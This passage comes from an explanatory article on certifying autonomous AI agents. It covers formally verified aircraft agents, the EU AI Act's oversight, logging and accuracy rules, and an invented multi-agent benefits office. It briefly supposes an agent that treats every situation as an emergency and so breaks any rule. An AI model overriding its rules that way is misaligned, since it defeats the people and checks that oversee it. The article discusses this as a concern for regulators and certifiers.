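| Rules | An agent makes decisions under the Rules of the Air | Its decisions obey every rule that applies | Model checking of the agent's program, runtime monitoring |
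| Principles | The agent handles emergencies that the rules don't cover | It chooses the least harmful option it has | Model checking against a ranking of outcomes |

Researchers have formally verified a decision agent for an unmanned aircraft against a subset of the Rules of the Air. Fisher and colleagues consider this kind of analysis necessary but not sufficient, because human pilots also have "airmanship", the ability to cope with events they were not prepared for. For example, if a failing aircraft must either cross a forbidden boundary into an unpopulated area or crash into a town, it should warn air traffic control and cross the boundary.

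An early attempt to verify such choices ranked the possible outcomes by how bad they are. A model checker can show that an agent always picks the best-ranked option it has identified, but not that the ranking is right or that the ground below is empty. Fisher and colleagues know of no proposals for testing the principles layer, so certifiers have the least evidence about this layer. They should also examine what makes the agent switch from rules to principles, since an agent that treats every situation as an emergency could break any rule.

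To decide what to require of the software, Fisher and colleagues suggest starting from how regulators license the people who do the job now. The software must be able to apply the rules a pilot has to know, but a written exam is a poor test for a program that can memorise the answers. Licensing tests also leave out abilities that examiners take for granted in a human pilot, such as noticing that a wing has come off.

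Caseworkers also need no rule to notice that something is wrong when a claimant appears to be 140 years old. The benefits office hardly needs a reactions layer, because it moves nothing physical. Its rules layer is benefits law, and the simplest principle for a strange claim is to pass it to a caseworker. The office then has to show that its agents recognise strange claims, which is much harder than showing that they can forward them.

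### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has been in force since August 2024 but applies in stages. Its requirements for high-risk systems will cover the uses listed in Annex III, including deciding whether people are eligible for public benefits. The invented office would almost certainly fall under these requirements.

*Article 15*, on the European Commission's website, requires a high-risk system to have an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout its life. The provider, roughly the organisation that develops the system or puts its name on it, must declare the accuracy figures in the instructions. The system must also be as resilient as possible to errors that arise from its interaction with people or other systems, which is the closest the article comes to covering failures between agents.

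The article sets no figure for accuracy. A provider could truthfully declare 99.5% overall accuracy for an office that gets half its student-grant claims wrong. The Act separately requires providers to look for bias that could lead to unlawful discrimination or harm fundamental rights, but it isn't obvious that errors affecting students with grants would count. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) also describes a gap between the article's legal terms and what machine-learning researchers mean by robustness.

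The Commission's *Article 14*, on human oversight, is more concrete. The people overseeing a system must be able to understand its limits, monitor it, override its output and stop it. The provider must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. The stop function must halt the system in a safe state. This takes some planning when there are several agents, because if a caseworker stops only the eligibility agent, the payment agent may keep paying from its queue.

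The Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising faces at a distance, so the benefits office would have to work out for itself what to log about each approval.

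None of these articles requires formal verification. A provider may offer a proof as evidence, and for the payment rule a proof would be better than any number of test claims, but the provider could also rely on tests alone. Railway rules are stricter. According to Fisher and colleagues, developers of safety-critical railway software must apply known best practices, including formal methods, although cost limits formal verification to the most critical functions, such as signalling and braking. A similar rule seems reasonable for public-service agents. It would require proof or exhaustive checking for the few properties that engineers can state exactly, such as the payment rule, and leave the rest to testing and human judgement.

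The Act also doesn't require an outside check of the benefits office. Under the Commission's *Article 43*, providers of most Annex III systems assess their own compliance (called internal control). The main exception is biometrics, where a notified body, an independent organisation designated by a national authority, sometimes has to take part. By Fisher and colleagues' definition, the office's agents would therefore start work without certification. The Commission has the power to require notified bodies for the other uses, and benefits decisions would be a good first choice.

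### Later dates and unfinished standards

The high-risk requirements were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law that amends the Act, postponed them less than a week before that date. The law firm behind Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026) considers this the most consequential of the changes. The new dates are:

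- 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, including benefits decisions.
- 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices.
- 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities that were already in use before the requirements applied, unless a significant design change brings them under the rules sooner.

If the benefits office starts its agents in November 2027 and does not change their design, it gains almost three years compared with an office that starts a month later. This rewards offices for launching early and then not improving the system, the opposite of what claimants need.

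The legislators blame the delay partly on late standards, which matter because the law is so general. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the European standards organisations CEN and CENELEC write the standards, and the Commission then checks them against the Act. Once the Commission publishes a reference to a standard in the EU's Official Journal, authorities presume that a provider who follows the standard complies with the requirements it covers.

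CEN and CENELEC originally had until April 2025 to deliver the standards. A timetable from the Council of the European Union gives a second deadline of August 2026 and projects delivery in the second half of that year. To save time, the two organisations decided to skip the final vote on a standard if the public consultation goes well. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) calls this exceptional and temporary. When the vote is skipped, comments from the consultation are held over until the next version, so a standard can take legal effect with known objections unresolved.

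The Official Journal published the reference for one standard, EN 18286 on quality management, on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. The standard covers how a provider organises its work but does not specify how accurate an eligibility agent must be. Luxembourg's government counts 18 published AI standards documents from the responsible committee and 35 in development in Portail Qualité's *Fiche technique AI Act standards*.

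### A system from several suppliers

Suppose the office buys its intake agent from one company and its payment agent from another, and turns a general-purpose assistant into its eligibility agent. Under the Commission's *Article 25*, whoever changes a system's purpose so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. The office would therefore have those duties for the eligibility agent, even though it may have thought of itself as a customer.

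The responsibility belongs with the organisation that combines the agents, because only that organisation can check the combination. But it needs information from the suppliers. Since the Omnibus, the assistant's original provider must share technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and must give access for testing. This duty doesn't apply if the provider has clearly specified that nobody should turn its product into a high-risk system. One sentence in the terms of use may be enough, and cautious companies will probably include it. If the provider has excluded such use, the office should buy a different product.

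The office must also have a written agreement with anyone who supplies a model, tool or component. Free and open-source suppliers are exempt unless they supply general-purpose AI models. The Omnibus added fines for breaking these duties. For a team of agents, the most useful agreement would be an assume-guarantee specification written as a contract. For example, the intake supplier could promise that every message will contain the claim number and a date in a fixed format, and that it will give thirty days' notice before changing either.

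*Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain* (2026), by the Brussels think tank CERRE, points out that real supply chains are often more complex and dynamic than the Act's fixed roles suggest. Agents make this worse because they can interact without anyone having combined them. If a claimant's personal agent negotiates with the office's intake agent, each agent has its own provider, but nobody is the provider of the combined system. The office must make its own system resilient to such interactions, but nobody has to assess what happens when ten thousand personal agents book interview slots on the same morning.

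### Aviation compared with clinics and benefits offices

| | Aircraft systems | Clinical agents that count as medical devices | Benefits agents in the EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who checks before use | The aviation authority | Usually a notified body | The provider itself |
| Main guidance | Long-established standards for design and software | Medical-device rules, with AI Act requirements from August 2028 | AI Act requirements from December 2027, with standards still in development |
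| Limit on severe failures | About one in a billion flight hours for each catastrophic condition | No general figure in the AI Act | No general figure in the AI Act |

Aircraft manufacturers can follow DO-178C, the main standard for aircraft software, which has a supplement on using formal methods as evidence. Accident investigators publish what went wrong, as they did after the Überlingen collision, and regulators can change the rules for every airline. Wrong benefits decisions are harder to notice, because they reach people in individual letters and most of the evidence stays in confidential files.

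Even in aviation, certification is mature for aircraft and pilots but not for agents. Fisher and colleagues found that the software standards contain little about autonomous operation. US rules for commercial drones under 25 kilograms require the remote human operator to be certified. In the EU, the Omnibus leaves the existing aviation authorities in charge and requires the Commission to take the AI Act's high-risk requirements into account when it writes aviation rules for AI safety components.

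Official rules are only beginning to mention agents by name. The Omnibus lists codes for the kinds of AI a notified body is competent to assess. Classical rule-based systems and generative AI each have their own code, while "agentic AI" appears under "other emerging AI technologies not covered by other codes". An assessor of a team of language-model agents could plausibly need both the generative and the agentic code, but neither shows that the assessor knows how to check interactions between agents. The list also won't affect the benefits office, which doesn't need a notified body.

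### What a change does to the evidence

Different changes affect different parts of the assurance case:

| Change | Evidence that still holds | Evidence to renew |
|---|---|---|
| The eligibility agent gets a new language model | Proofs about the payment code and the monitor | Accuracy tests, and tests of all three agents together |
| The intake agent writes dates in a new format | Proofs about the payment code | Tests of every agent that reads the dates |
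| The office adds another agent that can make payments | Accuracy tests of the eligibility agent | The workflow model, and the check that every payment goes through the monitor |
| Parliament changes the income limit | The proof of the payment rule | The specification, and the answer key for the test claims |
| A flood brings in claims from people without an address | Proofs about the code, within their assumptions | The specification, and the sample of test claims |

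The law uses a coarser test, which requires a new assessment of a high-risk system after a "substantial modification". The Commission's *Recital 128* applies this term to any change that may affect compliance, such as a new operating system or software architecture, and to a new intended purpose. It is less clear whether a new version of a language model counts. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) notes that AI systems change frequently and that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on the question in June. The legal test also depends on changes to the system, so the flood would probably not trigger a new assessment, even though it makes much of the test evidence irrelevant.

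If a system keeps learning in use, a change to it doesn't count as a substantial modification if the provider determined the change in advance and documented it for the original assessment. This exception could work well if the documented plan contains a real test. For example, the office might allow a monthly update of the program that reads payslips only if the new version makes no mistakes on 3,000 payslips it has never processed before. Without such a test, a plan for "regular improvements" would exempt almost any change.

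Staged deployment limits the harm while evidence accumulates. The agents could first decide claims in parallel with caseworkers, but only the caseworkers' decisions would count. The office could then let the agents handle 1% of its million claims a year. With an error rate of 0.5%, they would make 50 wrong decisions a year instead of 5,000. The office has to choose this 1% at random. If it starts with the easy claims, it will learn little about how the agents handle difficult ones. The Omnibus also extends the options for testing under real conditions, including in regulatory sandboxes, where an authority supervises the trial of a new system.

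Once the agents are in use, the Act requires providers to report serious incidents to the authorities, generally within 15 days of learning about them. One wrong refusal may not count as serious, so the office needs a lower threshold for its own records. Pan and colleagues point out that nobody can calculate a failure rate from incident reports without also knowing how much the system was used. Ten wrong payments in a thousand claims are much more alarming than ten in a million. They also distinguish failures of a component, of an agent's working loop, of its conduct and of the network of agents. If a report says only that "the AI" paid the wrong claim, readers won't learn that each agent met its own specification. All other offices with the same software should get the report too, because their systems have the same fault.

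Permission to operate means little if nobody can withdraw it. A withdrawal can be partial, like California's ban on Waymo's freeway driving. The benefits office could likewise lose permission to use agents for refusals but keep it for approvals. Somebody then has to do the agents' work, so an office that has dismissed its caseworkers can't switch the agents off without leaving people unpaid, and a regulator will hesitate to order it. The assurance case should therefore include a rehearsal in which the office runs for a week without its agents.

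### Paperwork and large firms

The common criticism that certification produces documents instead of safety has some merit. A provider under internal control judges its own work, and it can meet a quality-management standard with good procedures around a bad eligibility agent. Fisher and colleagues also mention that regulators never use many existing standards.

Abolishing the paperwork would leave claimants with only the vendor's word, whereas a written claim at least gives someone else a chance to refute it. A vague claim such as "The system undergoes regular quality review" is nearly impossible to refute, but an outsider who may draw the sample could easily refute a false claim that fewer than one in 1,000 decisions on student grants is wrong. An assessor should therefore choose the test cases, keep them secret from the provider, and publish the result.

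Critics also say that certification favours large firms. If an assessment costs €300,000 whatever the size of the supplier, it adds 30 cents per claim for a company that handles a million claims and €30 for one that handles 10,000. Large firms can also afford to send staff to years of meetings of the committee that writes the standards. The European Ombudsman has questioned the Commission about how transparent and inclusive that process is, and the committee has set up a task group on inclusiveness.

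In response, the Omnibus lets all small and medium-sized companies use a simplified quality-management system and gives them priority in the AI Office's sandboxes. This is defensible as long as it reduces the cost of showing that a system is safe without reducing the level of safety. A family that loses its home because of a wrong refusal is harmed just as much when the supplier is small. Governments could do more for small suppliers by paying for shared resources, such as secret test collections, verified payment code and standard contracts. The Act already allows the AI Office to publish model contract terms free of charge.
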